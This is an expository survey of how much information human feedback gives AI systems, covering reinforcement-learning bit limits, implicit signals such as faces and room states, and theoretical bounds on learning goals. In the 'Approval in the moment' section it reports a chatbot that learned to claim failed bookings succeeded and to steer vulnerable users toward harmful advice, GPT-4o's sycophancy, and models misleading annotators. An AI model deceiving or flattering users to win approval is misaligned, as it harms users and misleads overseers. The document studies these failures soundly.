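Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained a language model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn. The company therefore predicted that it could keep the model's eight billion parameters unchanged and train an add-on with three million. Training the add-on worked as well as training the full model. This result fits the estimate but doesn't confirm it. Networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the add-on could have held several million bits, far more than 320,000.

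In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. He estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task might take a million tokens to supply a single bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training.

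A success-or-failure verdict carries at most one bit on average, and only when the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, the average verdict carries only 0.08 bits, like the rarely used emergency stop. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing from another failure verdict.

Reinforcement learning has clearly worked, though one might conclude from these figures that it can't teach a model very much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, calls its success puzzling for this reason. Part of the explanation is that the figures are upper limits, and a model doesn't necessarily learn everything that pretraining offers. Ord adds that some bits are far more useful than others. Whether the model solved the task is almost always useful to know, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board usually isn't.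 He guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but won't produce the broad range of unplanned abilities that pretraining did.

In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when running a model. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on this are thin. Even if Ord is right, the ratio doesn't directly test the one-bit argument, since training can be slow for many reasons besides a lack of information.

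### Getting more from each review

Most of these verdicts come from programs that check answers automatically, but the limit applies to people too. If an owner inspects a week of housework and says only "fine" or "not fine", the robot gets at most one bit about thousands of decisions. This limit is not fundamental. Thinking Machines notes that other learning methods, such as training the agent to predict what it will observe, might extract much more from an episode. But those extra bits would mostly be about how the world works, and the agent would still need the person to tell it what she wants.

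She can tell it more by giving a more detailed verdict. Suppose she has spent ten minutes checking a job of 100 steps:

| What she says afterwards | Possible answers | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| A mark out of ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| Which five steps in a row were best | 96 | 6.6 |
| Pass or fail for every step | $2^{100}$ | 100 |
| A sentence of 60 characters | Many | About 60 |

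Jeon and colleagues suggest the third kind, picking out the best stretch of a run, as an example of feedback someone might invent that would fit their formula. With a mark on every step, the most information the marks can carry grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it reaches 100 bits only if each step is as likely to be wrong as right. If the robot gets 95% of steps right and its mistakes are independent, the marks carry about 29 bits.

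The figure for the sentence assumes one bit per character of English, as estimated earlier. Many of those bits reflect her phrasing, so the sentence carries fewer than 60 bits about her goal. But typing it takes six seconds, which adds only 1% to the ten minutes she has spent on the inspection. If even a tenth of the sentence's information concerns her goal, it gives the robot six times as much information about that goal as a pass or fail could.

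The training method has to be able to use that information. If a program converts her sentence into a mark out of ten and trains the robot only on the mark, the robot gets at most 3.3 bits of information from the sentence.

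## What can an agent learn from signals people do not mean as signals?

Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations take up people's time, which limits how many an agent can get. But people also frown, sigh, tidy up and rephrase their questions all day, whether or not a machine is learning from them. An agent that could use this behaviour as evidence of what people want would get far more signals without asking them for anything.

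Unintended signals are difficult to learn from because the agent has to supply the factor $P(x \mid g)$ in Bayes' rule, the probability that a person with goal $g$ would do $x$. A robot's owner and designers roughly agree on what a thumbs-down button means, but they have no such agreement about a grimace, so the robot needs a model of when and why its owner grimaces.

Suppose the robot picks the right cleaning product half the time, and she grimaces 60% of the time when it picks the wrong one. She also grimaces 30% of the time when it picks the right one, perhaps because she is reading the news. Her face then provides about 0.07 bits of information about each choice of product. A yes/no answer that is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits, or eight times as much. But if the robot makes fifty such choices while she happens to be in the room, her face provides about 3.3 bits without any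 effort from her. This works only if the robot roughly knows how often she grimaces at right and wrong choices. If it has the two rates backwards, each grimace at a wrong product makes it more confident in that product.

### Faces and brain waves

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn a model of facial reactions from data. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and it may come before or after the event that caused it. The researchers needed to know what people wanted in order to learn which reactions go with good and bad events, so they paid 17 participants according to the score of a simulated bus. The bus gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants were told only that their reactions were being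 recorded for research.

Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each recording beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best scored 78%, the only individual result that was statistically significant.

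A neural network trained on the recordings also beat guessing. Ten new people then watched a bus that updated its estimate of the rewards from their faces as it drove. It outscored a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. This required little information, since three kinds of object have only six possible rankings and identifying one takes about 2.6 bits. The network takes only the face as input, with no information about the task, so Cui and colleagues could also try it on people watching a robot arm sort rubbish. When they pooled the reactions of 14 people, the network ranked eight runs of the arm better than chance.

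These conditions were favourable because the participants sat in an isolated room with money at stake and little else to look at. An owner at home may be thinking about dinner, so the robot would first have to work out whether her expression had anything to do with the robot. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a robot is watching their faces may fake reactions to manipulate it.

Brain signals are presumably harder to fake. When someone notices an error, her brain involuntarily produces an error-related potential, a brief electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticises earlier systems for treating this response as a yes-or-no signal. Such a system can give the same output whether its decoder is 55% or 95% sure that she noticed an error. Many of these systems also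 need calibrating to each user.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added error signals decoded from people's brain activity to the reward of a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The arm learned faster than with sparse rewards alone, but its success rate was only sometimes higher and depended on the weight given to the brain signals. With the best-performing weight, learning was faster for every participant, though this comparison probably overstates the benefit because the weight was chosen by its results. Even a perfect decoder would reveal only that a person had noticed something wrong, and the robot would still have to find out what the person wanted instead.

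### What a room reveals

People also leave evidence of their wishes in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

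To turn this into an algorithm, they consider every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$. If $\theta$ describes a possible reward function, then

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta),$$

and the robot looks for the $\theta$ that best explains what it sees, taking into account its prior. Jeon and colleagues fit this into their own formula by treating the state of the room as Alice's choice from all the states it could have been in.

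Suppose a careless person has a 2% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful person never breaks it. A careless person's vase would survive 100 days with probability $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. If the robot starts at even odds, seeing the vase intact after 100 days raises its probability that Alice is careful to 88%. If the vase is in an attic she never visits, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she is careful.

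Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds:

| What the robot saw | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase near Alice's route | She wants vases intact | Went around the vase |
| A toy train in working order | She wants it intact and doesn't mind where on the track it is | Avoided the train |
| Two apples in a basket that had been empty | She wants apples in the basket | Picked apples without being asked |
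| A running train and one battery missing | She wants the train running, and dislikes batteries | Put the last battery in the train |
| An intact vase far from Alice's route | Nothing much about vases | Broke the vase |

A simpler robot that avoided all changes to the room did protect the distant vase. But it never picked an apple, and it immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving.

The last row of the table depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues didn't tell the robot where she started, it considered routes that would have taken her through the distant vase, and it left the vase alone. The robot also has to assume how long she has been acting. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to avoid but becomes worse at learning what to do. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that Alice doesn't care about apples.

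The researchers told the program how each world worked and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases. A robot in a real kitchen would have to learn both. The method also misses preferences that people have never had to act on. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there.

### Follow-up messages

Chatbot users often react in words. If an answer is wrong, they may say so, ask again or supply the missing detail. They are explicitly asking the chatbot to fix its answer, but they probably aren't trying to train a future model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) therefore treat such messages as implicit feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used two collections of real conversations to test whether knowing the content of a complaint helps a model more than knowing only that someone complained. The content helped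 on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such disappointing results come from the way researchers measure improvement. They had a language model plant four kinds of errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, giving 2,000 flawed answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers with or without a simulated complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried this on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

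| Answers | Model revising them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better. When the large model had written the revisions, the judge chose the working one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and only 34% of the real cases. A company that relied on this judge might conclude that users' complaints are useless.

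The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real conversations. In real conversations, "fixed" meant that the revision addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. Another model judged this, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

A learner also has to decide how widely a complaint applies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out feedback that reflected only one user's tastes, and kept 47.9% of the feedback. In their example of a personal complaint, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that generalized from this complaint would give vegan recipes to users who hadn't asked for them. Edits pose a similar problem, because a user who deletes a paragraph from a draft may have found it wrong or may have needed to fit the text on one page.

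### Showing and doing

Demonstrations are normally explicit signals, but the standard algorithms for learning from them assume that the person is just doing the task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people behave differently when they mean to teach. For example, someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken might make sure he sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat.

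Their model of a teacher starts from a learner who watches a run of behaviour $j$ and works out the probability of each reward function $R$. The teacher then chooses $j$ with probability

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that she more reliably picks the most informative run. In the same way, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, even though both sets are correct.

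In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points per step. Some people only had to score points and took efficient routes. Others knew that another person would learn from watching them, so they made detours over the safe colours and went back and forth. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. A standard algorithm learned the value of the tiles better from the people who were teaching, even though it modelled them as just doing the task.

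Ho, Cushman and colleagues later explained that this kind of teaching depends on shared understanding. If the learner knows that the demonstrator means to convey something, even a pause can be informative. A robot that recognises a lesson should therefore learn more from it, but it could also see a lesson where none was intended.

### Mistaking a person for a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare these two mistakes. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses the grass half the time and the pavement the other half, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass to show that the robot may too. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

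The robot starts at even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. When she was just walking and the grass is allowed, that certainty is false, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Mistaking teaching for walking is a milder error, because the robot still leans towards the right answer, though it keeps 0.92 bits of uncertainty that it could have removed.

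Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in every task where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$. Write $A$ for a person who just acts, $T$ for one who teaches, and $R_A$ and $R_T$ for robots that respond as well as possible to each. From worst to best, the pairings rank as

$$U(A,R_T) \le U(A,R_A) \le U(T,R_A) \le U(T,R_T).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot does at least as well as the other with the kind of person it expects. The middle one depends on the assumption that teaching helps $R_A$ at least as much as just acting does. So mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person.

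An agent can misread unintended signals if it assumes the person is teaching. For example, if an owner cleans a table but skips the legs because the phone rings, a robot that takes this for a lesson may conclude that it must never clean table legs.

Milli and Dragan tested their result on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. As predicted, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching was a worse error than the reverse. Surprisingly, the robot that never assumed people were teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

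Part of the reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. But the robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

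Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring goals. For example, it might predict an owner's wiping speed very well but be slightly wrong about when she uses soap, when only the soap matters. Their results suggest that robots should assume people are just acting, not teaching, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The evidence comes from 60 people on small grids and one model of teaching, so it doesn't show that robots should always ignore teaching.

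### Approval in the moment

Clicks and watch time are unintended signals that websites can collect from every user. They measure what held someone's attention, which may not be what she would endorse a week later. A thumbs-up is explicit, but training on it has a similar weakness, because the user judges one answer by what she knows and feels at the time.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a chatbot trained to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it gave therapy-style advice, and only 2% of users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognise these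 users and encourage them while advising the other 98% properly. This strategy earns the most approval because most users would have disapproved of the harmful advice.

Two remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues made safety data up to 75% of the training mix, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2% of users from the original model.

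The users in these experiments were language models, and some of their reactions were unrealistic. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible.

Within six months OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The training had included an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the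 problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the reaction of a small group of users who tried the model and seemed to like it. This trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was badly suited to catching a fault that such ratings had probably encouraged. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and said afterwards that it would add one to its pre-release checks. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

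### Are deliberate statements any better?

Signals that people give on purpose can also mislead an agent, as the ratings in the GPT-4o case did. Williams and colleagues think that paid annotators are open to manipulation too, because they don't see everything and make mistakes. They cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead annotators about facts and code. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its answers to her weaknesses as it could with a user.

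Deliberate feedback is also sparse. Liu and colleagues point out that asking users for it can disrupt what they are doing. And people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, as Alice did with the vase. An agent could not have learned from her instruction, however carefully it followed it, that she wanted the vase intact, but it could learn this from the state of the room.

An agent that uses both kinds of evidence has to decide what to do when they conflict. Shah and colleagues add the two reward functions, using a weight that they tune. They admit this is crude, because a reward function inferred from the room usually favours leaving things as they are, whereas an instruction usually calls for a change. They suggest the robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants. Asking would also work for a grimace, which is weak evidence that the robot is using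 the wrong spray but may be reason enough to check.

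## What can more feedback not settle?

When a robot isn't sure what its owner wants, it can usually ask her or keep watching. But some doubts remain however long it does this, because two different goals would lead her to do and say the same things. Others remain because her answers never convey part of what she wants.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Suppose a robot watches its owner clean her oak table, always with lemon-scented wood soap. She may want to protect the oak, or she may just like the smell. Everything the robot sees is equally likely under both goals, so the factor $P(x \mid g)$ in Bayes' rule is the same for each. If the robot starts at even odds, it will still be at even odds after a thousand cleanings.

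Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits whatever the person does because it makes every policy equally good. They excluded such answers by favouring reward functions under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the explanation that the owner wants nothing, but it doesn't help the robot choose between the oak and the smell.

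*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out what stays ambiguous about a reward function when a learner has unlimited data of various kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one adds a point whenever the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts a point whenever it leaves. If every job starts and ends at a charging dock in the hall, the extra points cancel out (ignoring discounting), so both functions rank completed jobs the same way even though they score some steps differently.

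The lemon soap is a harmful case. If the shop runs out of it, the robot might have to choose between unscented wood soap and lemon-scented spray, and the two goals call for different purchases. The robot could settle this beforehand by asking her to choose between them. This works if she chooses reliably and her goal stays the same across situations.

### Goals and mistakes

The noisy-choice formula for interpreting feedback has another ambiguity, because the reward appears only as a product with $\beta$, the person's reliability. If two runs differ in reward by $d$, she picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, which is about 95% whether $\beta = 3$ and $d = 1$ or $\beta = 1$ and $d = 3$. A careful person with a mild preference looks the same as a careless person with a strong one. If she is equally careful about everything, the robot can still tell which of her preferences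 are stronger. But if she is careful about vases and careless about soap, the robot may conclude that she cares more about vases than she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) took this much further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which represents how she turns her wishes into actions, mistakes included. The robot sees only her policy, $\pi = p(R)$. If she always cleans with spray, there are several explanations:

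- She wants spray, and she does what she wants.
- She wants soap, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She doesn't care, and uses spray out of habit.

Each explanation can be extended to predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so putting her in a new situation doesn't help.

The simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation, and proved that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any. A program can turn an owner who always gets what she wants into one who always does the opposite just by reversing the sign of her rewards and reversing how she chooses. The true explanation may well be longer, because it has to describe the particular mistakes people make.

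To learn what people want, a robot has to assume something about how their actions relate to their wishes. It might assume that they usually do better than chance at getting what they want, or that someone who regrets an action made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are more behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

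In practice, nobody thinks people want the opposite of everything they do, and a weak assumption rules that out. The difficult cases are more ordinary, such as someone who says she wants to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. She may want to smoke, or she may want to quit and be failing. The robot can't learn which from more receipts unless it has already decided how to weigh her words against her purchases.

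### A floor on the error

Even when every goal would lead to different feedback, the feedback may carry too little information to identify the right one. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, derives a limit on this information. A person's wish $U$ shapes her judgement $H$, such as "that was a poor job", which she expresses as a signal $Y$, such as 2 out of 5. Information can be lost at both steps. By the data processing inequality, the signal carries at most $C$ bits about her wish, where $C$ is the most that the narrower step can let through.

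Suppose there are $M$ equally likely wishes, each with an action that suits it. Costs run from 0 to 1. The right action costs at most $\varepsilon$, and acting on the wrong wish costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The agent starts with $\log_2 M$ bits of uncertainty and learns at most $C$, so at least $\log_2 M - C$ bits remain.
2. Suppose it guesses the wrong wish with probability $P_e$. Someone could clear up its uncertainty by saying whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit, and naming the correct wish if it wasn't, which takes at most $\log_2 M$ bits. So at most $1 + P_e \log_2 M$ bits remain. This is a version of Fano's inequality.
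3. Putting these together gives $P_e \ge 1 - (C+1)/\log_2 M$. Each wrong guess costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$.

The average cost, or risk, is therefore

$$\text{risk} \ge (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right),$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose the household robot has 1,024 possible goals and its owner's signal carries 4 bits. If the right action incurs no loss ($\varepsilon = 0$) and any mistake is a complete failure ($\Delta = 1$), the lower bound on risk is $1 - 5/10 = 0.5$. The robot will fail at least half the time, however well it uses the signal. To reduce the risk to 0.1, it would need a signal of at least 8 bits.

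The true risk can be close to this floor or far above it. Suppose the owner names the right goal half the time, and otherwise names one of the other 1,023 at random. Her answer conveys almost exactly 4 bits, and a robot that believes her is wrong half the time. If she instead reliably picks the right one of 16 equal categories, she also conveys 4 bits, but the robot then has to guess among the 64 goals in that category and is wrong 63 times out of 64.

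The floor also depends on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose she wants ten chores ranked by importance, and the loss is the fraction of pairs that the robot puts in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so specifying one takes 21.8 bits. The smallest mistake puts one of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, so $\Delta$ is 1/45. With the same 4-bit signal, the floor is less than 2%.

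### Would more labels help?

Cao concludes that adding labels can't lower the floor if the capacity and the number of possible wishes stay the same. This is correct, but the theorem covers only an agent that sees one signal about the wish it has to act on. Its training labels are about other wishes. The agent may learn from them how to interpret signals, but not what the person wants now.

A chatbot is in roughly this position if it has trained on a million ratings from other people and then gets one short message from a new user, but a robot that lives with the same owner for years is not. If its owner answers one yes/no question, the floor is 0.8, but ten perfect answers to different questions identify her goal. The theorem still holds if we count all ten answers as one signal with a capacity of 10 bits, which makes the floor zero.

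Whether repeated signals help depends on where the information was lost. If each signal comes from a fresh judgement, and their errors are independent given the wish, then $n$ signals can carry up to $nC$ bits. If they all express the same judgement, then

$$I(U; Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \le I(U;H),$$

and no number of signals can get past what the judgement contains. The table shows the floor for 1,024 goals when each label carries one bit, assuming that the labels overlap as little as possible.

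| Number of labels | Floor if each comes from a fresh judgement | Floor if all come from one 4-bit judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

An owner who approves a report because she didn't notice an invented source will approve it again. Asking ten more people won't help much if they all skim reports in the same way. Someone has to look up the source, or find out later what went wrong because of it. Labels that make people judge the report afresh are therefore more useful than more labels of the same kind.

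The theorem also assumes that the agent can't guess anything about the wish from its surroundings. An agent with a good prior would need fewer bits from her.

Cao leaves measuring the capacity to future work. The typing rate of about ten bits per second is only an upper limit for typed feedback. Cao also suggests that once a model has learned what the feedback reveals about people's wishes, further training fits it to quirks of the feedback, which could explain why chatbots flatter their users. This seems plausible, but the preprint reports no experiments. Flattery could also come from feedback that carries plenty of information about the wrong thing, such as how pleased the user feels.

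### How many bits does agreement take?

Nayebi (2026) studies how much people and AI systems would have to communicate before they agreed. The paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large peer-reviewed AI conference. Its model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each agent estimates how well the current situation scores on each objective. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of any objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

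The agents may start with different beliefs, but they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and never mishear each other. Even so, there are cases where the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Some of the increase from adding agents may be avoidable in practice, since an owner with twenty robots may not care whether they agree with each other. The formula gives a rate of growth with an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate how many bits a particular household needs.

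Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. For one owner and one robot, this follows only if the number of objectives is enormous. If the constant is 1, there are 1,000 objectives, and $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,024, the formula gives 40,000 bits, or a little over an hour of typing. Nayebi gets an intractable number by considering cases with as many objectives as there are possible situations, which can be exponentially many. The conclusion therefore depends on whether human values are like this, which the proof doesn't settle.

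A second bound depends directly on the number of situations, $D$. It covers protocols in which each bit can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and it grows as $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart their beliefs are at the start. A kitchen described by 30 yes/no facts has about a billion possible situations, so even a small initial disagreement could require a lot of communication. If the agents start with the same beliefs, $\nu$ is zero and the $D\nu$ term disappears.

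Rare situations are especially hard for agents with limited computing power, which learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way nobody wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. That goes a bit beyond the proof, since the agent would still have to reach one of those situations and exploit it. But the proof does support Nayebi's advice to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on the most dangerous situations. For example, an owner can tell a robot about kitchen fires without waiting for one to turn up in a random sample.

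For two agents with limited computing power and one objective, Nayebi calculates a number of steps to agreement far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. Nayebi also doesn't estimate $M$, $D$ or $\nu$ for any real person and AI system.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies communication in which the sender can remember more than the receiver. Suppose an AI system distinguishes five equally common kinds of situation where a person distinguishes only two. The system then has to send at least $\log_2(5/2)$, or about 1.3, bits per step for the person to be able to follow its intentions. Nixon tested the theory in eight small simulated environments. The agents were programs with a fixed number of memory states, so applying the result to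 people is only an analogy so far.

### Can outside evidence remove the floor?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026), another preprint, makes the broader claim that a system that learns mainly from people will keep making some errors, however much data and computing power it has. The main theorem assumes that all the system's information about the right answer comes from human signals, and that training finds the model that fits those signals best. It also assumes that this model is worse than the best available model by the true standard. This last assumption is nearly the conclusion, so the theorem adds only that more data won't close the assumed gap.

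Of the preprint's six further versions of the argument, the one based on causal inference is more informative because it gives a reason for the gap. If two possible truths would lead people to give the same labels with the same probabilities, no learner can use the labels to work out which is correct. Suppose 30% of reports contain an invented source and the reviewer never notices. A system trained only on her marks can do no better than treat every report as sound, and it will be wrong about 30% of them.

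RLHF does not necessarily produce a worse policy when people's ratings are more biased for some behaviour than for other behaviour, so another version of the claim, that it must, is false as stated. For example, a rater who doubles every score has a larger bias where the true score is larger, but she still ranks everything in the right order.

Rodriguez Dominguez argues that other sources of evidence can lower the floor or remove it. If $Y^*$ is the right answer, $S_H$ is the human signal and $S_A$ is some outside evidence, then

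$$I(Y^*; S_H, S_A) = I(Y^*; S_H) + I(Y^*; S_A \mid S_H).$$

The last term is what outside evidence adds to what people have already revealed. For the invented sources, that evidence could come from a program that looks up every reference.

In an experiment on school maths problems, the human signal alone identified the correct solution in a pair 69.6% of the time. An equal mixture of the human signal and an outside check did so 98.3% of the time, and the outside check alone 100%. The outside check compared each solution with the answer key, so this result illustrates the equation but hardly tests it.

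The experiment on real human preferences is less convincing. Three small models learned from 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and then predicted which answer people preferred in new pairs. Trained only on human labels, they were right 40% to 44% of the time, and the best mixtures of human labels with another model's scores reached 44% to 47%. Guessing would have scored 50%, and reversing every prediction would have scored higher than that, so something other than a shortage of information must have gone wrong. In a test with more data, the largest model's accuracy rose from 35% with 2,000 pairs to 46% with 16,000, so there is no sign that its error had reached a floor.

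Outside evidence is most useful when the right answer is a fact about the world. A program can check a sum or a reference without asking anyone, but it needs some evidence about an owner to find out whether she cares about the oak or the lemon smell.

### Are values simple enough to learn?

All these limits depend on how complicated people's wishes are. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that the inconsistency of human values may be a good sign, although people often worry that values are too messy and inconsistent for a machine to learn. Evolution could adjust people's motives only through a small number of channels in the brain, so their values may vary along only a few dimensions. Passing motives through so few channels would lose detail and make people inconsistent, but it would also leave less for a machine to learn.

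The post supports this with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner treats the reward as a weighted sum of $k$ features. With probability $1 - \delta$, it performs within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator if it sees

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The post uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The formula then gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. The post concludes that if values are complex enough to need 20 billion examples, "we are doomed".

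Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but fewer might be enough. If each of the 1,000 weights could take 100 values, specifying them all would take about 6,600 bits. A demonstration with 100 two-way decisions can carry up to 100 bits, so 67 demonstrations might be enough in principle. The number needed could be anywhere between 67 and the formula's much larger figure. Because an owner doesn't know her own weights, she can't type them in, although typing 6,600 bits would take only 11 minutes.

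The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers. It proposes a test but doesn't report running it. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over roughly the first 150 comparisons and then level off. The post cites a study in which four components of a language model's internal activity reproduced nearly all the effect of preference training. This shows that a model can represent preferences compactly, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

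One commenter objected that simple drives don't imply simple values. The brain's built-in rewards might be easy to describe, but people also learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. An AI system trained with a simple scoring rule can likewise learn complicated things from complicated data.

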